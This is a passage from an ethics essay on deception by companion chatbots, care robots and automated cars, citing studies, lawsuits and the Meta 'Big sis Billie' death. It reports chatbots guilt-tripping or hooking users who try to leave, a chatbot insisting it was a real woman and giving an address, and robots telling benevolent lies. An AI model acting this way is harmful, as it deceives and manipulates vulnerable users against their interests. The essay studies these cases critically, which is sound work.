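Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. The share rose above half among the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, while the app still has time to change her mind.

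The researchers audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, tempted the user with a reward for staying, or ignored the goodbye.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

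To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the team had 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table gives the average results.

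| Reply to the farewell | Extra time spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
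| Claimed need: "I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to fourteen times, but the comparison is with people who received a neutral goodbye, who hardly stayed at all. The largest effect was about 80 more seconds and three more messages. That is little for one evening, though it could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

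The hook kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies tended to provoke annoyed answers. People did not stay out of enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and about 43% contained a polite reply. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

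These results only partly support the drafters' fear. The claim of need is almost exactly the abuse they described, but it had the smallest effect of the five and made people much more inclined to quit. The hook kept people longest. It involved no claim of suffering, and it made people no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did. Companies that want to avoid a backlash therefore have a reason to drop the claim of need and keep the hook.

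De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept anyone talking, but they point out that guilt usually requires established closeness, and the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It did not test claims of need, and neither length resembles a two-year relationship. Someone who has confided in a companion every night since her divorce may respond very differently when it says it needs her.

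The audit also cannot show that anyone at these companies designed the replies to retain users. A language model trained on human dialogue and fiction might beg people to stay without being told to. Intent matters less if, as Sharkey and Sharkey argue, developers are responsible for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen. Any company can repeat this audit on its own product, and Flourish's result suggests that a companion can avoid this behavior.

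### Relief from loneliness and the risk of dependence

De Freitas also led a study which found that talking with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness, chiefly because people felt heard. Participants talked for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion that the researchers had built on GPT-4. A week is too short to show whether the benefit lasts or whether people start to avoid human company.

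The evidence of harm mostly concerns heavy users. AIBM reports that these users are often vulnerable and isolated, and that researchers have documented dependency and symptoms resembling withdrawal when a service shuts down. It is hard to tell cause from effect, because heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people also have more reason to use a companion heavily. De Freitas does not regard attachment to a chatbot as harmful in itself, but thinks it becomes dysfunctional when, for instance, a sudden update makes a companion respond inconsistently.

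Companion chatbots could both benefit and harm users, and a defender of the apps might ask regulators to weigh one against the other. But users can feel heard without being told that the chatbot will suffer when the conversation ends, so a company that wants to justify such pleas would have to show that the pleas themselves help users.

### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually a chatbot. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had made the chatbot, "Big sis Billie", available in its messaging app. He had never regained his mental focus after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a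 Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), reconstructs what happened from the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot flirted in every message after that. He told it that he had suffered a stroke and was confused. When he wrote that he would not die before meeting it, the chatbot replied that it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested waiting until they had met, and it proposed meeting in person.

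A man repeatedly asked a companion chatbot whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him a street address and a door code. His family tried to keep him at home, but he left in the evening to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta disclosed in a notice at the top of the conversation that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, appeared beside her picture.

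Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", the celebrity with whom it had created an earlier version of the character. Reuters had also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages. The standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet users, and they allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, calling them erroneous. It kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults.

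Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still suggesting dates. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it developed a version for them, according to Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026). Because the suspension applied only to teenagers, it would not have helped a confused 76-year-old man.

The chatbot's claim to be real did not directly cause the fall, and a man in his condition might also have misunderstood a chatbot that admitted it was a machine. But he had doubts and asked whether it was real. His daughter thinks he probably would not have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not said it was. Nothing in the transcript suggests it tried to sell him anything. But current and former employees told Reuters that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement,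 so Meta had a commercial interest in flirtation even when the user spent no money.

### Lawsuits over minors and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot he felt he had fallen in love with. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and others from Colorado, Texas and New York. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that they did not admit liability in Garcia's case. So no court has decided whether a chatbot's declarations of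 love can make it a defective product.

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, but states continued to sue it. Kentucky sued in January 2026 over harm to children. Pennsylvania sued in May, alleging that a chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. In October the company filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company expects to sell the business by early December. If no suitable buyer appears, it will close the platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). A coalition of state attorneys general has told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address users' safety and privacy.

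Similar claims have been made about general-purpose chatbots. The parents of a 13-year-old girl have sued Google over her conversations with Gemini. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that, according to the complaint, she exchanged thousands of messages a month with the chatbot and asked it how to stop.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how their chatbots affect children and what the companies do to limit harm. The inquiry gathers information and does not accuse the companies of breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have published findings yet. A broader FTC investigation of AI companies became public on 30 September 2026. In *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*,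 Keith (2026) says it examines the risks that increasingly autonomous systems pose to consumers.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Public debate has focused on children, but the lawsuits also involve adults. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) counts at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character.AI's owner by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. These cases are too few to show who is most at risk, but a rule protecting only children would miss many of the people who say chatbots harmed them or their relatives.

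"Vulnerable" in Principle 4 can be read as a list of groups, such as children and people with dementia. Such a list is easy to apply, and a company can check a user's age, but it can miss people who are easy to exploit. A healthy woman of 40 may be far easier to exploit in the month after her husband's death than a year before. Wongbandue would also have been hard to place on a list, since he had not yet had his dementia screening.

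Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, think that eliminating deception would be pointless, because people readily become attached even to inanimate objects. They propose that designers vary the degree of deception according to the user's vulnerability. Carli (2024) develops the idea in her doctoral thesis, *Deception in social robotics*, where she criticises laws that assume some people are immune to manipulation. She argues that everyone is vulnerable, to a degree that varies with the situation, because everyone depends on other people and on institutions. This vulnerability becomes a weakness only when nothing counterbalances the dependence. She therefore proposes examining what makes a user dependent on a particular machine, and whether its design and the law give the user enough resilience.

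The farewell experiments fit Carli's view, since the manipulative replies worked on ordinary adults who had barely used the chatbot. One objection is that if "vulnerable" covers everyone, it restricts nothing. Carli could answer that the degree of dependence matters. A man who uses a companion twice a month to practise his Spanish depends on it very little. If he starts talking to it for six hours a day and stops seeing friends, the same plea to stay could do him serious harm.

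Companion companies can hardly claim, as a toy manufacturer could, that they have no way of knowing which of their customers are lonely. According to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, the attorneys general allege that Character.AI's owner stores and analyses users' emotional and health-related disclosures and their patterns of use, partly to make money from them. Wongbandue wrote to Billie about his stroke. A company that uses such information to personalise a companion can also use it to stop the companion from flirting, although that would require monitoring very private conversations.

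### Levels of anthropomorphic deception

Franziska Babel and two colleagues have proposed a way of grading how far a machine pretends to be like a person. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, ask whether the machine claims humanlikeness, agency (acting on goals of its own) and selfhood (lasting identity and feelings). Each claim builds on the one before, which gives four levels:

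- At Level 0 the machine makes none of these claims. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner belongs here, even if its owner gives it a name.
- At Level 1 it has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine. Babel and colleagues think this should be the standard for most uses.
- At Level 2 it speaks as though it had intentions of its own and does not correct people who believe it. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" is an example, and there should be a strong reason for it.
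- At Level 3 it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self. They would allow this only in rare cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives.

They require informed consent at every level, through a conversation in which the user learns the system's purpose, the methods it may use and the risks. A clause in the terms of service would not be enough.

A single sentence can change a system's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, but drops to Level 1 if it adds that it is a robot and cannot love anything. Babel and colleagues place Replika at Level 3 because it claims to love and miss its users. They consider it debatable whether relief from loneliness justifies these claims, given the risk of addiction.

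Big sis Billie went further than the description of Level 3, because it claimed to be a real woman with a flat in New York. The case also shows that the rule about corrections needs tightening. Meta's notice that AI generated the messages was a correction of sorts, but it came before the false claim, which contradicted it. A correction should lower the level only if it follows the claim and the machine does not later contradict it.

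The framework is less useful for judging the farewells. "I need you!" is plainly Level 3. The hook claims no emotion beyond a wish to say something, so it probably belongs at Level 2, yet it kept people more than twice as long. A machine can put a lot of pressure on someone with very little pretence. Because the levels measure only the pretence, a regulator would still have to ask what the machine is using it for.

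### Whether adults can choose the illusion

Replika tells its customers that the companion is an AI, and it may seem patronising to forbid an adult a machine that says it missed her if she wants one. People pay for novels that make them cry and don't feel wronged by the novelist. Someone who is housebound or has had bad experiences with people may prefer a fictional partner to none.

Berzuk and colleagues doubt that information makes such a choice fully free. They argue that people respond to social cues by instinct, and that even a properly informed person may be unable to resist forming a relationship with a machine. However, they are writing about robots, which they say affect people more strongly than characters on a screen. Their argument is also too broad, because people cannot help being moved by films either, and that does not invalidate their decision to watch one.

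A better reply is that agreeing to a fiction does not mean agreeing to everything the company does with it. Unlike a novel, a companion chatbot can detect that the user is leaving and produce a plea at that moment. The participants who kept repeating that they wanted to go had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but it is hard to see how they had agreed to its attempts to keep them there. Danaher's ethical behaviourism would not help the company much either, because even if behaviour is the right evidence to consider, a plea that appears after four messages from a stranger is poor evidence of affection.

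New York requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and California requires reminders every three hours for minors. Many people hope such reminders will keep the choice informed, but the evidence on whether they work is mostly indirect. The participants in De Freitas's experiment knew from the start that Jessie was an AI companion, and manipulative replies still delayed their leaving. Babel and colleagues cite the philosopher Marchegiani's argument that people can keep applying human social norms to a chatbot even when they know what it is. The participants' polite goodbyes to Jessie seem to be an example.

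A user may mistakenly believe that a human is writing the messages, or she may know the companion is a machine but feel that it will be hurt if she leaves. A reminder that it is a machine can correct the first mistake but may not correct the second, because she already knows that. For the first mistake, the timing of reminders probably matters more than their frequency. Wongbandue's entire transcript runs to about a thousand words, so a notice shown every three hours might never have appeared while he was reading. An honest answer when he asked whether Billie was real would have reached him while he was in doubt.

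### The five questions applied to companions

Companion chatbots can mislead children, confused adults and healthy adults, though not all about the same thing. Wongbandue wrongly believed that Billie was a real woman and that she was waiting at the address. A typical Replika user is wrong at most about the companion's feelings. That is a smaller error, but it can last for years and influence how the user spends her evenings and her money.

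Users gain comfort from companion chatbots, and companies seek revenue from the time users spend with them. That revenue does not always cover the costs. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before its bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. But a company can exploit people through deception without making a profit, and one that is losing money may be even more tempted to hold on to its users.

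Adults can consent to a chatbot's persona, including its declarations of love, if they understand that it is fictional. This consent does not extend to pleas to stay once they have decided to leave. Young children cannot give this consent, and Wongbandue never did, because he did not know the persona was fictional.

A user can usually find out that a companion is a machine, but it is much harder to learn whether the sadness it expresses when she leaves is a chance product of the language model or something the company keeps because it works. De Freitas and colleagues needed 1,200 conversations to see the pattern. The register that Principle 4's drafters proposed would help only if companies had to record how their companions respond when people try to leave.

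## A care robot that tells white lies

Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. A robot in her home does the chores and monitors her mood and vital signs. One day she asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot has a record of his death, but Maria cannot remember that he died.

Rosero and colleagues (2024) wrote a story about a woman named Maria to find out what people think of deceptive robots. In it, a care robot tells Maria that her husband will be home soon. People dispute whether a robot can believe anything, but this statement contradicts the robot's own information, so it is natural to call it a lie.

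Unlike Paro and companion chatbots, which mislead people about their own nature, this robot misleads Maria about the world. Danaher thinks such external-state deception raises no special philosophical issues, because a robot may deceive in the same situations as a human. If he is right, what human carers do should show what Maria's robot may say.

### Four possible replies

The robot could tell Maria that Steven is dead. In *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) explain that carers try to keep people in the early stages of dementia oriented towards reality by mentioning the date, the weather, and the person's age and close relationships. In the later stages, this can cause distress. Maria might grieve as if hearing of Steven's death for the first time, then forget and ask again.

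The robot could lie, as it does in the story. Carers call a lie therapeutic when they tell it to benefit the person in their care. Cox and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where a dead parent is and hears that "they'll come tomorrow". Such a lie may calm Maria, but it also gives her something to wait for. She may refuse to go to bed until Steven arrives, or ask every ten minutes why he hasn't come.

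A third option is to change the subject, perhaps by asking Maria to help choose lunch. Cox and colleagues describe a survey of Norwegian nursing homes in which staff distracted residents with photographs while washing them. The researchers who ran the survey classed this as "informal restraint", together with white lies, persuasion, offers and threats. So a carer who changes the subject avoids saying anything false, but may still be steering someone who would otherwise object.

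Finally, the robot could respond to the feeling behind the question. It might say, "You're thinking about Steven. Tell me how you met." Dementia carers call this validation, and Cox and colleagues cite a therapy of this kind among the approaches for the later stages. The robot would have to choose its words carefully, since "What is he like?" would imply that Steven is alive.

Only telling Maria the truth challenges her false belief. Validation and a change of subject may therefore also deceive her in the broad sense, which includes maintaining a false belief. But neither adds a new false belief or makes her expect Steven at the door.

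A good carer chooses between these replies by watching the person, because the same woman might have been able to bear the truth two years earlier, or even that morning. Cox and colleagues doubt that present robots can do this, since a robot would have to judge how impaired someone is and recognise when orientation to reality would be better than a lie.

### Matthias's four conditions

In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), Andreas Matthias argues that a robot's deception can be permissible, and sometimes morally indicated, if it meets four conditions. Cox and colleagues summarise them as follows: the deception must be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, not lead to harm, and be transparent. Matthias was mainly concerned with users who misunderstand what a robot can do, so applying his conditions to a lie about a dead husband extends them somewhat.

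The lie could be in Maria's best interests if the truth would only hurt her. But her best interests also depend on the alternatives. If talking about how she met Steven would calm her just as well, the lie is harder to defend.

It is hard to see how the lie increases her autonomy. Arguably, she can decide what to wear and whether to go into the garden only if she is calm, but lying is only one way to keep her calm. For someone with milder dementia, the lie would plainly reduce autonomy. A widow who believes her husband is coming home may put off decisions about her money or her house that she can still make.

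The lie has probably done no harm if Maria smiles and returns to her tea, but it has harmed her if she stands at the window until dark.

The requirement of transparency makes more sense if the deception must be transparent to someone other than the listener, because a lie announced to the listener does not work. The robot could keep a record of what it told Maria, and her daughter and doctor could read it and object. On this reading, the lie in Rosero's story fails the condition, since nothing in the story suggests that anyone else knows what the robot says.

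### Isaac and Bridewell on good reasons to deceive

Isaac and Bridewell, whose account Danaher adapted, are more permissive. They hold that a deceiver breaks the standing norms of a conversation, such as truthfulness and relevance, for an ulterior goal. Danaher explains that they think this can be right if the goal is important enough to override the norms, and that we should therefore sometimes want robots to deceive us.

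Deception in this sense includes paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. If the robot answers Maria's question by remarking that the roses are in bloom, the remark is true but still deceptive by their definition.

The standing norms also vary with the conversation. In one of their examples, a friend asks what you thought of his poem and you reply, "you must have put a lot of work into it". This is evasive, but they think it meets the expected standards because friends want to preserve their rapport as well as exchange information. Similarly, Maria may want company or reassurance more than a time of arrival. If so, a reply about how she met Steven gives her what she was asking for and may not violate any norm. That defence does not cover "he will be home soon", because outright falsehoods violate the norms even in a conversation about feelings.

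The lie can therefore be justified only by its purpose, which is to spare Maria pain. Most people would accept that this purpose is good, but that doesn't show the deception was needed to achieve it. This is the weakness of the account, at least as Danaher presents it. In a thesis on deceiving patients, Rosalind Abdool adds the missing requirement. She would allow deception only where there is a significant chance of benefit and no plausible alternative offers a better balance of benefit and harm. By her standard, the robot should first try responding to Maria's feelings, and lie only if that fails.

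However, there is an argument for lying straight away rather than trying evasion first. *Can deceiving patients be morally acceptable?* discusses a patient who will probably die in surgery and who asks her anaesthetist, moments before losing consciousness, whether she is going to be all right. The paper favours lying over an evasive answer, which might make her suspicious. Maria too might notice that the robot has not answered her and conclude that something has happened to Steven. But the anaesthetist has to reassure the patient for only a minute or so and is unlikely ever to be found out, whereas the robot will have to answer Maria again tomorrow.

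### Autonomy, lost trust and lies by the thousand

One objection to the lie is that Maria has a right to know that her husband is dead, and the robot should not decide which facts about her own life she can bear. Late-stage dementia weakens this objection, because the truth cannot help Maria plan if she forgets it within minutes, and her right to know does not oblige her to hear the news repeatedly. The objection still has some force, because she may have cared all her life about facing facts and may have said so when she was well.

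The objection is stronger when the robot lies to get Maria to accept care. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) compares deception by machines with white lies between doctors and patients, and asks what a patient is consenting to if the doctor will not reveal the whole truth. If the robot falsely says that Steven wants Maria to take her tablets, and she takes them for his sake, she has not really agreed to the treatment.

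Another objection is that the lie could damage Maria's trust in the robot. She may forget it, but she may also have a clear hour in which she remembers the funeral and wonders why the robot said Steven was on his way. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, reviews earlier experiments and reports that most found people trusted a robot less, and wanted less to do with it, once they knew it had deceived them. In one experiment, trust fell when a robot merely suggested that it could lie.

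Maria's daughter may also lose trust in the robot. Suppose she rings from work to ask it whether her mother has eaten. If she knows that it tells her mother comforting lies, she may wonder whether it is lying to her too. Strict limits on whom the robot may lie to, and about what, would help, but only if she believes that the robot keeps to them.

The most serious objection concerns repetition. Cox and colleagues note that a therapeutic lie may become less effective the more often a carer uses it, so the carer has to think of new ones. Once "soon" no longer satisfies Maria, the robot may have to add that Steven is working late or that his train has been delayed, and someone then has to keep the story consistent. Cox and colleagues are unsure whether people would accept a robot that was free to invent such lies.

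A white lie programmed into care robots can harm many more people than one told by a human carer, whose mistake usually affects a single household. The carer has also usually known the patient for months, while the manufacturer has met none of the people who will hear the robots' reply. Suppose ten thousand robots, each caring for one person, wrongly classify just one user in a hundred as having late-stage dementia. A hundred people would then hear that a dead husband or wife is coming home, although they could have coped with the truth or already knew it.

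Lies on this scale could also harm people who never hear them. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* draws on the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of "cumulative harm", the damage that many small lies do together even when each seems harmless. If the public learned that care robots lie to people with dementia, a man with a recent diagnosis would have reason to doubt everything his robot said, including reminders about his medicine.

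This objection is more pressing because a company could use a language model to produce a robot's replies. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral consistency of these models, includes a model's answer to nearly the same case. The answer mostly defends lying to a mother with late-stage dementia about her husband's death, though it warns of the risk to her trust. It also claims, without naming any, that most care ethicists would permit limited, benevolent deception. A robot running on this model might repeat the same confident judgement in every home, whether or not it suited the person living there.

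But a robot's white lies could be easier to oversee than a carer's. Nobody reviews the lies that tired carers make up at night, and Cox and colleagues note that some deception in care homes results from staff shortages. A manufacturer could publish its robot's policy, have doctors and families criticise it, and correct it in every robot at once. Cox and colleagues suggest that a company with central control over its robots' conversations, and records of them, might face more lawsuits or need stricter oversight. Either could make the company more cautious.

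Danaher's claim therefore needs qualifying. A lie that would be wrong for a carer would also be wrong for a robot in the same situation. But a robot's reply is usually a general policy, so a lie that is acceptable from a carer who knows Maria may be unacceptable from a robot.

### What people accept

Rosero's team recruited 507 people online and kept 498 after screening. Each participant read one of three stories, one for each of Danaher's three kinds of deception. The team asked participants whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive and how much they approved of it, on a scale from −100 to +100.

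| Story | Average approval | Called it deceptive | Said it could not be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells Maria that her dead husband will be home soon (external state) | +22.7 | 55% | 6% |
| A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house (hidden state) | −74.6 | 73% | 36% |
| A robot in a shop complains that it will be sore after lifting a couch (superficial state) | −39.3 | 55% | 23% |

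Maria's robot was the only one of the three that people approved of on average. Participants found its lie about as deceptive as the complaint about soreness, so their approval must have depended on something else. When asked how one might justify the lie, 64 of the 169 people who read Maria's story mentioned preventing harm and another 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. The published study, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, points out that these answers fit Isaac and Bridewell's account, in which a more important norm overrides the norm of honesty.

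The average of +22.7 is a rating, not the percentage of people who approved. The standard deviation was 59.4, so many answers were far above or below the average. Only 110 of the 169 readers identified the lie as the behaviour they had been judging, and some of the others may have been rating the robot's work in general.

People are much less tolerant of lies that could themselves cause harm. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts in early 2020 about two situations. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and false encouragement might keep him from giving up. In the other, an adult or a robot could let a child win at Connect Four, either by playing badly on purpose or by letting the child cheat. The public gave their own opinions, while the experts applied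 formal theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

When the learner had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public was significantly less willing to allow deception over the pills than in the game. The experts agreed under four of the five theories, all except social justice theory. When each learner had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care. The expert results are fragile because the sample was small and the researchers excluded "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of responses about the pills and 38% of those about the game.

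Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison in early 2023. Cruz and colleagues ran three online surveys, with 86, 82 and 78 usable participants. The first survey described a human deceiver, the second described a robot, and the third also described a robot but included videos of most scenes. Each participant answered several questions about each situation, so the percentages below are shares of all answers, not of people.

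For pill-sorting, people accepted deception by a human in 24% of answers, and by a robot in 14% in the text survey and 23% in the video survey. For the game with a child, they accepted deception by a human in 71% of answers, but by a robot in only 51% in each survey. Those who opposed lying about the pills mostly worried that a mistake could injure or kill someone. Some who opposed letting the child win said that children need to learn how to lose.

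These results are compatible with the approval for Maria's robot. False praise for badly sorted pills could lead someone to take the wrong dose, whereas the lie in Rosero's story prevents pain and does no obvious harm. The robot surveys also suggest that people may hold machines to a stricter standard than humans, at least over a board game. Danaher cites studies which found that people judge robots by consequences more than they do other people. But in the text survey, 38% of those who completely rejected false encouragement by a robot said that a robot must always tell the truth.

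All these people were judging stories or videos. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that Rosero acknowledges the limits of written scenarios and wants to see experiments in person. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a 2020 field study, tested a live robot with older adults in two retirement villages, for eight sessions over four weeks. When interviewers asked whether the robot was emotionally deceptive, 21% of participants said yes and 79% said no. Everyone who said yes had a medium or high score for attachment to it. But the robot only displayed emotions and did not lie about anyone's family. A live test of Maria's case would mean telling bereaved people with dementia that dead family members were coming home, and an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse.

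### Why approval does not settle the matter

Rosero's participants were 37 years old on average and were judging a robot that lied to someone else's mother. They might answer differently if they had just been diagnosed with dementia themselves.

The story also offers few alternatives to the lie, and each has a drawback. Maria will probably ask again if the robot ignores her, the truth may bring back painful memories, and nobody can ring her doctor every time. Asking her about Steven or changing the subject is not mentioned. Someone who approves of the lie may therefore mean only that it is better than cruelty or silence. Researchers would have to offer people both the lie and validation to learn which they prefer.

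Even a well-informed majority can be wrong about what one person owes another. Sharkey and Sharkey, drawing on Bok, note that people used to tell well-meaning lies to the sick and dying, which is now uncommon. A survey at the time might have found strong support for such lies, but that would not have shown that patients had no right to the truth.

Surveys still help a designer by showing which reasons people find persuasive and which kinds of deception would make families feel betrayed if discovered. Respondents strongly disapproved of the robot that filmed secretly, which is a warning against hiding a camera in Maria's robot.

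### How Principle 4 applies to Maria

Maria is a vulnerable user on any reading of the principle, and a robot programmed to say that Steven is coming home is arguably designed to deceive her. But the principle prohibits deceptive design only if it exploits the user, and a lie told solely to spare Maria grief does not exploit her. The prohibition, which is the strongest part of the principle, therefore does not cover a deliberate lie to someone who is almost defenceless against it.

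The same lie can serve different purposes. Cox and colleagues define therapeutic lies as lies told for the benefit of the person receiving care, yet the uses they list include reducing the time carers spend on explanations. If a care company has its robots say "soon" because a conversation about Steven would take ten minutes of a nurse's time, it is giving Maria false hope to save money, which begins to look like exploitation.

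The looser version of the principle prohibits exploiting people through "the illusion of emotions and intent". It does not apply to the lie about Steven, because the lie concerns neither the robot's emotions nor its intentions, but oddly, it could apply to a sympathetic reply. If the robot says "I miss him too", it claims a feeling it does not have, and a company could use that sympathy to make Maria depend on the robot. The robot can avoid this by naming only Maria's feeling, as in "You miss him".

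The demand for transparency is that the robot not hide that it is a machine, so a robot could meet it and still lie about Steven. Transparency does offer Maria some protection, because she may give the robot's answer more weight if she mistakes it for her doctor or a relative who has just spoken to Steven. In Rosero's story, the designers keep the robot's conversations short so that she will not confuse it with such people. A 2024 focus group on using a robot in group therapy for people with dementia, described in *What helps, what hinders?*, went further. Its members wanted the robot's appearance, voice and behaviour to leave no doubt that it was not human, and wanted participants to be able to see that a person was controlling it.

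The drafters' commentary adds that people should perhaps be able to learn what a robot was made to do. For Maria's robot, that should include the fact that it may tell comforting lies. Her daughter could then ask when it lies, who approved the wording and whether she can switch the lies off. This disclosure would also satisfy the most workable reading of Matthias's transparency condition.

The robot misleads Maria about her husband's death. The lie is for her benefit if it calms her and nothing honest would, but for the company's if it replaces a conversation that someone should have had with her. She cannot consent now. As with Paro, her family could have asked her soon after her diagnosis. Without her answer, a relative who decides for her may agree to the lie only if it is in her interests.

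In most deceptions, being able to discover the truth protects the person deceived. Maria could learn the truth from someone else, but learning it is the harm that the lie is supposed to prevent, and she may not remember it long enough to use it. Her protection has to come from people who know the truth and can check what the robot tells her. If she has no family or friends to do this, the case for letting a robot lie to her is much weaker, because only the company that runs it would know what she had been told.

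## A car and a rescue planner that mislead people for their own good

Unlike Maria, who could not have used the truth about her husband, a healthy adult usually can use the truth, so a machine that misleads one needs a different justification. One possible justification is that the deception leaves everybody better off, including the person deceived. Researchers have explored this idea with an automated car that shows another driver a false signal and a planning program that gives a rescue worker a false reason for its plan.

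### A car that signals the wrong intention

Engineers are developing displays for the outside of automated cars, such as light strips or LED panels, that show other road users what the car is about to do. These could help when a driver wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car and no traffic light protects the turn. Both vehicles may slow down, then speed up, and end up in each other's way.

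In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) ask whether such a display (an external human-machine interface, or EHMI) should ever show something false. They model the encounter as a signalling game. The sender is an automated car going straight on, which can keep driving or yield. The receiver is a human driver, who sees the car's signal and can turn or yield. The signal need not match what the car then does, and the model assumes that the driver believes it.

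The payoffs represent safety and comfort, which the researchers inferred from how sharply each vehicle accelerates or brakes. To estimate the payoffs, they extracted 484 left turns from 90 minutes of aerial video of a junction in Shanghai. The best version of the model predicted the drivers' choices with 83.3% accuracy.

The car's software first works out which order of passing gives the highest total payoff for the two vehicles. Suppose the car should go first, but its display shows that it will yield. The other driver believes this and still prefers to wait. Because he expects the car to slow down and reach the crossing point later, he brakes harder to arrive after it. The car drives on as planned, and the gap between them widens. The reverse can also work. If the display shows that the car will go first when it is going to yield, a driver who decides to go ahead anyway accelerates harder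 to get clear.

In the model, one of these deceptions succeeded in 40 of the 484 encounters, or 8.3%. Among encounters with a gap of less than three seconds, deception lengthened the average gap only slightly, from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the car went first and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the driver did.

### How a false signal can help both sides

The example below uses invented numbers, not figures from Liu and colleagues. The car will keep driving no matter what the driver does. Higher numbers are better.

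| The driver's choice | What he expects if the car drives on | What he expects if the car yields | Actual result for him | Actual result for the car's passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | −10 | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Brake gently | 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If the display truthfully shows that the car will drive on, the driver brakes gently because he expects a payoff of 4, but he and the passenger each get 2. If the display falsely shows that the car will yield, he brakes hard because that looks best to him. He then gets 3 and the passenger gets 4, so both are better off than with the truthful display.

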